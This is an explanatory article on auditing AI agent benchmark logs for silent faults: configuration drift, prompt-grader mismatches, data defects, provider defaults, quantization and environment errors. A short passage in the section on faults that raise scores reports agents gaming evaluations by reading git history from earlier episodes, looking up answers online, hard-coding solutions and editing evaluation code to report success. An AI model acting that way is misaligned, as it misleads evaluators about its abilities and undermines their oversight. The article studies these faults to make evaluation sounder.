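# Checking evaluation logs for configuration, prompt and data faults in AI agent benchmarks

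## What an evaluation log records and how faults enter a score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for judging each attempt, and they usually publish one score per agent, the share of attempts that passed. The score depends on the model, but also on the hosting company's settings, the software wrapped around the model, the machine the agent works on, the task data and the grading code. A mistake in any of these can change the score without producing an error message. To find such a mistake, an evaluator has to open the evaluation log, the full record of a run, with its settings, prompts, model outputs, tool calls, tool results, errors and grades.

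### One episode from task to score

Capture-the-flag challenges are a common test of hacking skill. Someone hides a string of text, the flag, on a computer, and the agent passes if it finds the string. *Inspect*, the documentation of an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, includes an example of such a test in about twenty lines of code. Those lines contain nearly every part of the test that can go wrong.

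For each task, the benchmark supplies an instruction, the files that belong on the computer and the correct flag. One attempt at a task is an episode. Inspect uses the term "sample" for this, and Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial".

A language model only produces text. A scaffold turns it into an agent by adding prompts, tools and a control loop. The scaffold in the example provides a tool for running shell commands and another for keeping a to-do list, allows up to three submissions, and includes a prompt that describes the model as a capture-the-flag player. In Inspect, any code that takes a task to an answer is called a solver, and in an agent evaluation the solver contains the scaffold.

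At each step, the scaffold sends the conversation so far to the provider, the company that hosts the model, and gets back text or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a shell command, the command runs in the environment, here an isolated Docker container that behaves like a small separate computer. The output joins the conversation, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The grader, which is code or a model, then determines whether the episode succeeded, in this case by checking whether the submitted answer contains the flag. The harness is the infrastructure that launches the episodes, hosts the environment, records the log and calls the grader.

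Some graders check what the agent changed in its environment instead of reading its answer. A flight-booking agent may report a booking, but as Anthropic points out, the result that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. Such a grader can give a wrong score if the database started in a bad state, even if the agent and the grading code both worked correctly.

These parts sometimes overlap. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that benchmarks often ship with their own scaffold and that providers build tool calling into their interfaces. A published score therefore always describes a model running in a particular scaffold and setup, even where a leaderboard lists it under the model's name alone.

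### What the log holds

Kirgis and colleagues divide the contents of a log into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task instructions and constraints, the scaffold's configuration (including its tools and stop conditions), and any system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation). Execution covers each model response, any reasoning the provider exposes, the tool calls, and the results and error messages they return. It can run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. Outputs are the final submission and its grading. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because brittle matching rules or an inconsistent model judge can give clear behaviour a misleading grade.

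The transcript is the part of the log that shows one episode message by message. People usually read the transcript, but a fault may show first elsewhere in the log. Logs also contain timestamps, token usage and error codes, which *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists as metadata. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.) If forty episodes all stop at almost exactly the same token count, a limit probably stopped them, and a reader can suspect this from the metadata without reading the transcripts.

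An Inspect log has fields for the run's status, a description of the task and model, a plan listing the solvers and generation settings, the individual episodes, the aggregate results, usage statistics and any error. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that an evaluator can also export the configuration of a finished run and launch a new run from it. The export contains much of the resolved configuration, meaning the settings that took effect after all defaults and overrides. But if the evaluator leaves a setting blank, the provider may fill in a value on its own servers, where the harness cannot record it.

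The same problem affects the prompt. The exact text the model read can be hard to recover from the log because three parties contribute to it. The benchmark supplies the task, the scaffold supplies instructions and tool descriptions, and the provider may add more text. Anthropic documents that it automatically adds a system prompt when a request contains tools. For Claude Opus 4.1, this prompt was 346 tokens if the model could choose whether to use a tool and 313 if the request required it to use one. Microsoft notes that, for OpenAI models, function descriptions go into the system message. The model therefore receives different prompts in two runs with identical instructions if one run offers an extra tool.

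By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error, but an option keeps them all. Even a complete set of raw requests omits any text the provider adds after receiving them. The evaluator can recover exactly what text the benchmark and the scaffold added, but has to rely on the provider's documentation for what the provider added.

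How much a gap in the log matters depends on the question. The execution record is enough to count how often an agent ran a certain command, but a reviewer judging whether the agent cheated needs all the instructions and constraints it was under. If part of the prompt is missing from the log, the agent may never have received the rule it seems to have broken.

### Three types of fault

Configuration drift is an unintended difference in resolved configuration between runs whose scores are compared. Suppose an evaluator tests one model in March and another in June from the same configuration file, which does not set a maximum response length. In May, an update to the client library, the code that sends requests to the provider, raised the default from 4,000 tokens to 16,000. The June model can finish long programs that the March model had to cut short, and it scores higher. The fault is in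 comparing the two scores, since neither run is wrong on its own. It would not be a fault if the evaluator had raised the limit on purpose and reported it.

A score can include responses from a model other than the one requested. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes an Inspect option that has a different Claude model answer a request when the requested model's safety filters decline it. The log records which model served each response. If the option was accidentally on in one run and off in another, two scores under the same model name come from different mixtures of models, and only someone who checks that field will know.

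A solver-prompt mismatch is a conflict between the prompt's instructions and what the solver, tools or grader provide or require. For example, the instructions might be to write the answer to answer.txt, while the grader checks only the agent's last message. An agent that writes the correct answer to the file and ends with "Done" then fails, while one that ignores the file and puts the answer in its last message passes, so the benchmark rewards agents for not following instructions.

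A data-quality fault is a defect in the tasks, the reference answers or the stored records, such as an incorrect reference answer, a leaked answer or a missing grade. Suppose a task is to count the customers in a spreadsheet who placed an order last year, and the reference answer is 318. Someone then removes nine duplicate rows from the spreadsheet but forgets to update the reference answer. The correct count is now 309, so every agent that counts correctly fails the task.

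The same symptom can fall under any of these definitions because they classify faults by which things conflict. A Python package missing from the environment is drift if it was present for one agent and absent for the other, a mismatch if the prompt lists it as available, and a task defect if no agent in any run could have solved the task without it. Telling these faults apart matters in practice because the repairs differ. The repair for drift is to rerun one of the agents, for a mismatch to correct the prompt, and for a defective task to fix or drop it.

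A token limit is harder to classify. Inspect lets the evaluator cap the tokens, messages or time that an episode may use. When an episode reaches the cap, the harness stops it without raising an error and grades whatever is there, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. For example, two agents might each have a cap of 500,000 tokens and reach it on a third of the tasks, with a prompt that doesn't specify how long they may work. There is no drift, because the cap is the same for both, and no mismatch, so it is unclear whether the cap is a fault.

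Whether a token cap is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is about what the model can do, the cap is a defect in the tasks, because it fails agents that were still making progress. The effect can be large: Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis of cyberattack evaluations in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of token use, up to 50 million tokens. If the claim is that this model, in this scaffold, with 500,000 tokens, passes a certain share of the tasks, then the cap is part of the specification and the score is correct. The log shows how many episodes ended at the cap but not which claim the score was meant to support, so the evaluator has to state that in advance. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guidance for a public collection of benchmark implementations, advises evaluators who set a limit to have a capable model attempt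 the task first and see how much it uses.

The first claim concerns internal validity, a term from measurement theory. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a benchmark has internal validity if high-scoring agents really are capable and low-scoring agents are not. External validity is whether that capability carries over to real use. Kirgis and colleagues use token limits to show that the distinction depends on the aim of the evaluation. A cap that threatens internal validity when the evaluation targets general capability becomes a problem of external validity when it targets one fixed setup. All three types of fault damage internal validity, though drift does so only when someone compares two scores.

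### Why the faults stay silent

Some faults raise an error, such as when a container dies, a provider's server stops answering or the grading code crashes. By default, Inspect aborts the whole run at the first such error, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, and the evaluator then fixes the cause or tries again. These faults therefore tend to disappear before publication, and the faults that remain in a published score are mostly those that never raised an error.

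An episode can score zero for reasons other than the model's ability. The agent may call a program that nobody installed. The shell returns "command not found", which the harness treats as an ordinary tool result, and the agent tries a few workarounds, gives up and is graded zero. In other episodes, the provider's safety filter blocks a request and the provider returns a normal response marked as a refusal. The agent stops and the episode goes on to grading, where it typically scores zero, which UK AISI describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An agent may also solve the task but end the conversation in a way that never triggers the grader, so the harness stores a zero by default. In the results, all three zeros look the same as the zero of an agent that was not good enough to solve the task.

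Some harnesses distinguish a wrong answer from no answer in the log of each episode but lose the distinction in the summary. Inspect has a separate label for each, but both count as 0.0. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* warns that the default averaging step converts the no-answer label to 0.0 before the metrics run, so the aggregate score does not show which kind of failure occurred.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, explains why agent benchmarks are more exposed to scoring faults than older question-answering tests. Those tests compare a string with a reference once, in one function, and the grading rarely depends on anything the model did earlier. In an interactive agent benchmark, the grader runs only when the episode formally ends, which depends on the agent's behaviour. Several layers of software log the same model call, so a total can count it twice. Some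 graders replay the reference solution in the environment the agent used, and the replayed actions can end up in the agent's own record. Grading code also changes while old scores stay on the leaderboard. Each arrangement is sensible on its own, and Liu thinks a code review of any one component would probably have passed it.

There is less evidence on how common the resulting errors are. Liu audited two leaderboards and found errors in both, but concedes that the expectation of more elsewhere is based on how the errors arise, not on a survey. That reasoning is fairly good, since most interactive benchmarks share the mechanisms that cause them.

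### Faults that raise a score

So far the faults have mostly lowered the agent's score, sometimes by a lot. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first ran on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, it scored 42%. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and tasks that could not be reproduced exactly because they involved chance. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%, so the 53-point gain does not measure the effect of the fixes alone.

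Faults can also raise a score. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier episodes. Each episode should have started in a clean environment. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have also inflated their scores by finding the answers to benchmark questions online, returning hard-coded solutions, and editing the evaluation code to report success.

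Retrying after errors can also raise a score. An evaluator can set Inspect to rerun episodes that crash, which is sensible after a network failure. But if the crash comes from a bug that only certain inputs trigger, the agent gets extra attempts at those inputs. UK AISI therefore advises comparing the retried episodes with the rest.

Faults that raise a score are probably harder to notice than faults that lower it. A task that every agent fails looks odd, and Anthropic treats a pass rate of zero over many attempts as a sign of a broken task more often than of an incapable agent. But when agents pass a task for the wrong reason, the result looks like progress. An evaluator who opens the log only when a score is disappointing will fix the faults that lower scores and miss those that raise them, so published scores will drift upwards.

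### The graded fraction

For skipped grades there is a simple piece of arithmetic that shows how much of a score they account for. Let $N$ be the number of episodes in a run, $G$ the number that reached the grader and $P$ the number that passed. If the harness counts every ungraded episode as zero, the reported score is $P/N$, and

$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{G}{N} \times \frac{P}{G}.$$

The reported score equals the graded fraction, $G/N$, times the pass rate among graded episodes, $P/G$. Suppose two agents each pass 60% of their graded episodes, but one reaches the grader in 95 episodes out of 100 and the other in 50. Their reported scores are 57% and 30%, so the first agent appears nearly twice as good, even though both have the same pass rate on graded episodes. Liu found an agent on the public leaderboard HAL that reached the grader in only about half of its episodes.

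Dividing the second agent's 30% by the fraction of episodes that were graded gives 60% again, which is right only if the ungraded episodes would have gone like the graded ones. That may well be false. For example, if the agent ends its conversations oddly on just those tasks that confuse it, its true score is below 60%. Without an assumption about the ungraded episodes, the graded fraction gives only bounds on the score, and finding the score itself requires grading the missing episodes.

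The identity also requires ungraded episodes to count as zero, and not every harness counts them that way. MASEval, a software library for agent evaluation, recommends leaving infrastructure failures out of the calculation. In its example, 92 of 100 tasks received a score and 60 succeeded, so it reports 60 out of 92, or 65.22%. Counting the other eight as zeros would give 60%, which is 0.92 times 65.22%.

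Inspect also leaves ungraded episodes out unless the evaluator tells it otherwise. UK AISI works through a run of four episodes: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error during scoring, and one where the grader model's verdict was unreadable. If the run continues past the error, the accuracy is 1/2, because only two episodes count. If the third episode had instead crashed while the agent was working, and the evaluator had asked for crashed episodes to be graded anyway, its unfinished state would presumably have scored zero, and the accuracy would be 1/3. If both missing grades were stored as zeros, it would be 1/4. The agent did equally well in all three cases. UK AISI provides one command that excludes chosen episodes of a finished log from its metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts, so the same log can yield either figure.

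Evaluators should therefore report the fraction of episodes that were graded, whichever convention they use. This fraction shows how far ungraded episodes lowered the score if they count as zero, or how much of the benchmark the score covers if the harness drops them.

The fraction has to be calculated from the log's records of individual attempts, because the summary can leave out missing scores. Evaluators often run each task several times, and Inspect averages the attempts before it counts how many tasks have a score. Under the default settings, a task with one correct attempt and one ungraded attempt averages to 1.0, and the summary lists it as one scored task and no unscored ones. The summary also doesn't count a missing score as unscored if the grading code returned nothing.

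## Default settings and faults at model providers

When an evaluator leaves a setting blank, the benchmark library, the client library or the provider supplies a value. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* examines these defaults mainly through one test, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The test needs no tools or environment, so one would expect two evaluators to run it in much the same way.

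### One benchmark in four libraries

Most evaluators run GPQA-Diamond from a library that implements many benchmarks, and few use the benchmark's original code. Epoch AI compared the versions in four such libraries and found that they differ in the prompt and the default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1.0 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

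| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Form of answer requested | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None | None | 0.0 (models behind an API) |
| OpenAI simple-evals | Yes | Last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | No | A letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | No | Last line with "Answer:" and a letter | One generic line | 0.5 |

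Even within simple-evals, GPT-4.1 gets a one-line system message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets a lengthy one and reasoning models get none.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download and host, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Six points would look like a clear lead on a leaderboard, but with 198 questions it is weak evidence of a real difference. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

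$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.030,$$

or about 3 points for a single run at 77%. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 3.0 \approx 4.2$ points, so it has to exceed about 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The six points are also the gap between the highest and lowest of several scores. By this formula, four runs with exactly the same true accuracy would show a gap of about that size on average.

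The formula somewhat overstates the noise. It treats every run as a fresh sample of questions, but all the settings used the same 198 questions, so part of the error cancels out in a comparison. A stricter test would compare the settings question by question, which requires a log of each question's result. But Epoch AI also saw scores vary over a similar range when it repeated one implementation unchanged, which does not depend on the formula.

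A test of this size could miss an effect of two or three points, and other models may be more sensitive. On its public benchmarking hub, Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet over 16 runs of GPQA-Diamond. The score reported for its release was 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, because people who publish scores often leave out the prompt and temperature. Some models on the hub, such as Yi-34B-Chat at 15%, score below the 25% expected from guessing because they did not write their answers in the requested form.

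To establish which prompt and temperature a run used, a reader needs a log with the complete messages and the temperature in the request. The request has no temperature to log if the harness doesn't set one. Epoch AI doesn't set one on the hub, so each model runs at its API's default. *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, reports this sensibly, with a dash in its settings table wherever the harness set no value, so readers can tell a chosen temperature from a provider default.

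### The same model at different providers

Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, whose weights are public. Evaluators often reach these hosts through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many providers. To measure how much the provider matters, Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each. It also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with the model as both the agent and the simulated customer. The harness retried failed requests up to three times and scored the question as wrong if the last retry failed. OpenRouter paid for the credits used on its platform, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

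Every model's score differed between providers, by amounts that varied from model to model. With four runs per provider, the difference between two providers' scores has a standard error of at most about 2 points at this level of accuracy, so larger gaps need an explanation other than chance. Epoch AI found several such explanations in the responses.

Some providers returned rate-limit errors, refusing requests because too many were arriving. This mostly affected GLM-4.6, at six providers including Fireworks and DeepInfra. Questions that still fail after the retries lower the score, as ungraded episodes do when they count as zero. In the log, each of these questions has an error, usually code 429, in place of a reply.

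A rate-limit error can be harder to find in an agent run. While building HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) found that an agent that neither retries nor passes on the error fails silently, and the evaluation counts its answer as incorrect. The evaluator then needs the provider's raw responses, since the scaffold's messages may not mention the error.

AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks returned some replies that were empty or broke off before the token limit. If the provider returns such a reply as a normal response, there is no error to trigger a retry by the harness. Providers normally attach a stop reason to each reply, showing whether the model finished, reached the limit or requested a tool. To find the faulty replies, an evaluator needs the stop reason and output token count for every call, and can then look for replies with no final answer and a count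 well below the limit.

SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut off replies at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request allowed more. The requested limit in the log can therefore be wrong, and the real one has to be inferred from the output token counts. If a request allows 64,000 tokens and the longest replies all end at 16,000, the real limit is almost certainly 16,000. A reply of 40,000 tokens shows that the limit was at least that high. The limit can't be inferred from a run in which every reply is short.

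Other providers had stated token limits that were too low for the test. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly, and dropped providers that allowed less. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers also offer different context windows, the total text a model can take in at once. These differences probably matter more for agents, because their conversations grow with every tool call.

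A few requests hit the harness's own ten-minute timeout. They are easy to spot if the log records each call's start and end times, because they all last almost exactly 600 seconds. A few replies repeated the same passage until they hit the token limit. Their stop reason is the same as for any other reply that hits the limit, so you can tell only from the text that a higher limit would not have helped.

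Timeouts and low limits mostly affect long replies, and the model probably writes its longest replies to the hardest questions. An evaluator who excludes the affected questions would therefore tend to overestimate the model.

Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in its provider test because it wanted to measure how providers complicate benchmarking. A low score in this test can therefore mean that the provider serves the model badly or that it often fails to answer, and only the error count shows which. The more usual practice is to make sure that no errors remain before reporting a score, and Epoch AI does this on its hub except in pathological cases. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) also follows this practice. External errors stopped fewer than 1% of its runs, and its developers reran them.

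Providers did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that new models often have serving bugs that providers fix over time. This is awkward for independent evaluators, who want to publish results for a new model as early as possible.

### Reasoning effort

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they produce while working on a problem before answering. On Amazon Bedrock, gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels because the correct setting did not get through from OpenRouter. This fault produces no error or broken reply, and the logged request contains the right value. Evaluators can detect it by logging the number of reasoning tokens for each call and making a few calls at another effort level to check that the number rises with effort.

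A setting can get lost at several points on the way to the model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a provider that doesn't support a parameter can still receive the request by default, and will ignore the parameter. Evaluators can exclude such providers by turning on `require_parameters`. LiteLLM, a library that translates requests between providers' formats, has a safer default. Its *Drop Unsupported Params* explains that it raises an error when a model doesn't support a parameter, unless the evaluator sets it to drop the parameter. Dropping unsupported parameters makes it easier to run one script on many models, but it can leave some of them at a default reasoning effort that the evaluator didn't choose.

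Providers also change the names of these settings. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study that ran models from several companies, reports two such changes during its evaluation period. Claude Opus 5 began to reject an older way of switching on reasoning. Gemini 3 replaced a numerical reasoning budget with named levels, and a request that sends only the old budget gets the model's default level without an error. The study's code drops or replaces any parameter that a provider rejects and records this in every result file. Other evaluations would benefit from keeping such a record, but it would not reveal the Gemini change, because the provider did not reject the old parameter.

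Even a setting that reaches the provider may not mean what its name suggests. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM translated "high" effort into a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not disclose what its levels mean. Two models at "high" may therefore get very different amounts of reasoning. This problem affects one of HAL's best-known results, that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The comparisons covered four models, three of which were Claude models that went from no reasoning to the 4,096-token budget. For those three, the result is only weak evidence about whether a larger budget would help. HAL also ran most configurations only once, so some of the 36 comparisons could have had the opposite result by chance.

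The default effort level can change during a series of runs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the company lowered the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and restored it on April 7 after complaints. An evaluator who ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February and again in March, without setting the effort, would have compared two effort levels. The change did not affect evaluators who called the model through the API. Evaluators could find the difference by checking the effort value in each request, if the log includes the requests that Claude Code sends and not just the command that started it.

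Some services don't run models at the reasoning effort the user requests. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) audited seven relays, which resell access to models. Some gave less reasoning than requested, while others ran low-effort requests at a higher level. At one of the latter, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as at a relay that served it correctly. Running requests at a higher level can also raise the benchmark score of a low-effort configuration. The bill can help detect this, as can the token count if the relay reports it truthfully.

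### API formats and lost reasoning

An API format is the layout of the requests and responses between the harness and the provider. Most providers accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so an evaluator can use it for nearly every model. Epoch AI warns that doing so can reduce performance. OpenAI reports up to 3% better results with its newer Responses format on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Anthropic supports only some of its features through Chat Completions.

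The largest difference Epoch AI cites is 23 points on tau-bench, from the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax (2025) gives a more specific account of that number. Its model M2 reasons between tool calls, and the standard Chat Completions format has no way to send this reasoning back with the next request. At each step the model then sees its earlier tool calls but not its reasons for making them. MiniMax compared runs that kept the earlier reasoning with runs that discarded it:

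| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tau^2 (a successor to tau-bench) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The comparison measures the effect of lost reasoning more than the effect of the format. MiniMax's own version of the OpenAI format has an extra field for the reasoning, and an evaluator who uses Anthropic's format but forgets to send the reasoning back also loses it. The company that reported the figures recommends its own API in the same post and gives no margins of error. It is believable that losing the reasoning lowers scores, but the drop on SWE-bench Verified is small enough to be noise.

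On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use had not caught the bug, and Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the reported problems at first. The company fixed the bug on April 10 but did not publish a score for its effect.

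Readers can confirm that a model kept its reasoning only if the log contains raw requests from later steps of the episode with the earlier reasoning in them. A transcript that displays the reasoning is not enough, because the scaffold can save reasoning to the log and still leave it out of the next request. By default, Inspect keeps only the first few raw requests, so it would also miss a bug like the one in Claude Code, which appeared only after a long pause.

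### Changes behind a fixed model name

A model name in a log is weak evidence of which model answered. Kapoor and colleagues report that the provider Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint (the address that receives requests for the model) to a newer version, R1 0528, on the day that version was released. The endpoint kept its old name, so runs from before and after that day appear to test the same model.

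Providers also often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter, in its default settings, could send one call to a provider with 4-bit weights and the next to a provider with 8-bit weights. OpenRouter's current documentation says it chooses a provider for each request by weighted random selection. Follow-up requests stay with the same provider while that provider still has the conversation in its cache, and a retry after a failure goes to a different one. A run can therefore use several versions of a model across episodes, and sometimes within a single episode.

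An evaluator can prevent this by naming the exact endpoint, such as `deepinfra/fp8`, and switching off fallbacks. More requests may then fail when that provider has trouble, but those failures are visible in the log, unlike a change of weights. Either way, the log should record which endpoint served each call.

Providers sometimes remove parameters that scaffolds rely on. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped support for an argument that makes a model stop at a chosen string, which broke many scaffolds. Developers had to change the scaffolds' code before testing the new models, which makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. This failure was noticeable, but if LiteLLM had been set to drop unsupported parameters, a scaffold might have kept running while the model wrote past the point where it should have stopped.

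Faults in a provider's servers can change a model's output even when nobody meant to change the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises three such faults from August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a server misconfiguration corrupted some output, and a compiler bug disturbed the choice of tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. An evaluator could hardly have found any of these in a log of settings, since every setting in it was correct. To match a run to such an incident afterwards, an evaluator needs the dates and times of the calls.

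*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Its method requests a single token and compares the model's token probabilities with those from the previous day. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. The study could not confirm what had changed. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. A shift in token probabilities may not change a benchmark score.

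The effect on scores is less certain. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B and found that scores ranged by 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9.5 points is about three answers, and the gap between the best and worst of 19 endpoints is partly due to chance. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and found that accuracy often changed by several points. The models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations, mostly because their scores were far apart to begin with. Differences of this kind matter mainly when models have similar scores, as they do in the comparisons people argue about.

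Two identical setups can produce different results. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) started a server twice with the same options and used the differences between the two runs as a baseline for judging the effect of quantization. It also cites a 2025 study in which accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the number and type of processors and how many requests the server handled together. Epoch AI describes the effect of spreading a model over several processors as measurable but small. Before blaming quantization for a two-point drop, an evaluator should rerun the unquantized model to see how much its score varies between runs.

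### Testing a provider before the run

A log records what the evaluator requested more reliably than what the provider did, so some developers now test the providers. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, published a set of tests alongside Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users had reported strange benchmark scores, a significant portion of which came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in reasoning mode, so a library default of 0.0 cannot take effect there. The API also checks that each request includes the earlier reasoning.

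The tests first check whether a provider enforces the required sampling settings. A provider that passes is then tested on two image benchmarks, a long mathematics test that can expose damage from quantization, a tool-calling test and a coding benchmark for agents. The full process takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. That is a small amount of computing for a provider but a lot for an academic group that wants to run one benchmark.

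An earlier version of the tool-call test uncovered a serious fault in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the test sent 4,000 requests to Kimi K2. On Moonshot's own API, 1,286 replies ended in a tool call, all valid. On vLLM, the model produced only 218 valid calls. As a security measure, vLLM discarded an argument that adds a marker at the end of the prompt to show where the model's turn begins, and it did so without raising an error. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

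In an agent benchmark, this would have looked like a model that was bad at using tools. In the log, 3,705 replies had the stop reason for an ordinary finished answer, compared with 2,679 on the official API, but that is a useful clue only to someone who has the official numbers. The decisive evidence was the exact prompt that vLLM assembled, which evaluators can inspect on their own server but usually not at a commercial provider.

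After Moonshot and vLLM's contributor fixed this and a related prompt fault, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, often because the model called a tool that the current request did not offer. EvalScope, an evaluation library with its own copy of the test, gives a rough pass threshold of only 0.73 for a provider's agreement with the official API on when to call tools. The repaired vLLM server scored 0.84 on a similar measure even though about a quarter of its calls were invalid, so their validity needs a separate check.

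Tests like these work best against accidental faults. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work which concluded that software alone cannot reliably detect a subtle substitution of one model for another. Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own API as the reference, though evaluators with private test questions may not want to send them there. Besides running the published weights, Kimi's official API corrects the labels of earlier tool calls and prevents the model from calling tools that the request does not offer. Part of the official score comes from this extra software, so a third-party provider could run the weights correctly and still score lower.

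## Missing tools and memory limits in the test environment

A missing program or a lack of memory in the test environment can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise solve. These errors are fairly easy to find in a log, but it is harder to show that one caused the failure, because agents also run into errors in episodes they still pass.

### Tool errors in passed and failed episodes

Kapoor and colleagues searched HAL's logs for these errors with Docent, a program from the research organisation Transluce that uses language models to look for a given pattern in transcripts. They scanned 1,634 transcripts from 36 pairings of a model and a scaffold. The transcripts came from three benchmarks: CORE-Bench; AssistantBench, where agents look up information on the web; and SciCode, where they program scientific algorithms. They searched for failures in using tools and, separately, for environmental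 barriers, such as a crashed browser, an unavailable file or a package that the agent could not import.

Agents met at least one barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, they almost never completed a run without a failed tool call. The detailed figures also cover the episodes that passed:

| Benchmark | Tool failure, failed episodes | Tool failure, passed episodes | Barrier, failed episodes | Barrier, passed episodes |
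|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 32.1% | 24.5% | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 97.7% | 100% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 89.7% | 83.9% | 40.3% | 10.6% |

A pass on SciCode here means at least one correct subtask, because every agent solved fewer than 10% of the full tasks. A pass on AssistantBench means any score above zero.

Every SciCode episode that passed contained a tool error, so the presence of one in a failed episode is not, alone, evidence of why it failed. Agents often read the error message and try something else. In one SciCode episode, the scaffold blocked the import of `numpy.random`, and the agent switched to Python's own `random` module and succeeded.

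Barriers are more closely linked to failure, but the AssistantBench figures overstate the link. On that benchmark, Docent flagged a barrier when an episode ended without a final answer for a reason other than the 20-step limit or repetition of the same failed action. An episode with no answer can hardly score above zero, so this definition probably produces most of the gap between 56.4% and 2.3%.

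The published rates for CORE-Bench allow a rough estimate of how many failures the barriers caused. They imply that about 28% of episodes passed. Out of 100 episodes, about 72 failed, 29 of them with a barrier, and 28 passed, 3 of them with a barrier. Agents therefore failed 29 of the 32 episodes with a barrier (91%) and 43 of the 68 without one (63%). If the 32 had also failed at a rate of 63%, 20 of them would have failed instead of 29. On this estimate, barriers caused about 9 of the 72 failures (12%), although they appeared in 40% of the failures.

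The estimate assumes that the tasks with barriers were otherwise no harder than the rest. If harder tasks also need more packages, which seems likely, the true share is below 12%. The estimate also assumes that Docent's flags are correct. Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked samples for other questions but not for these two.

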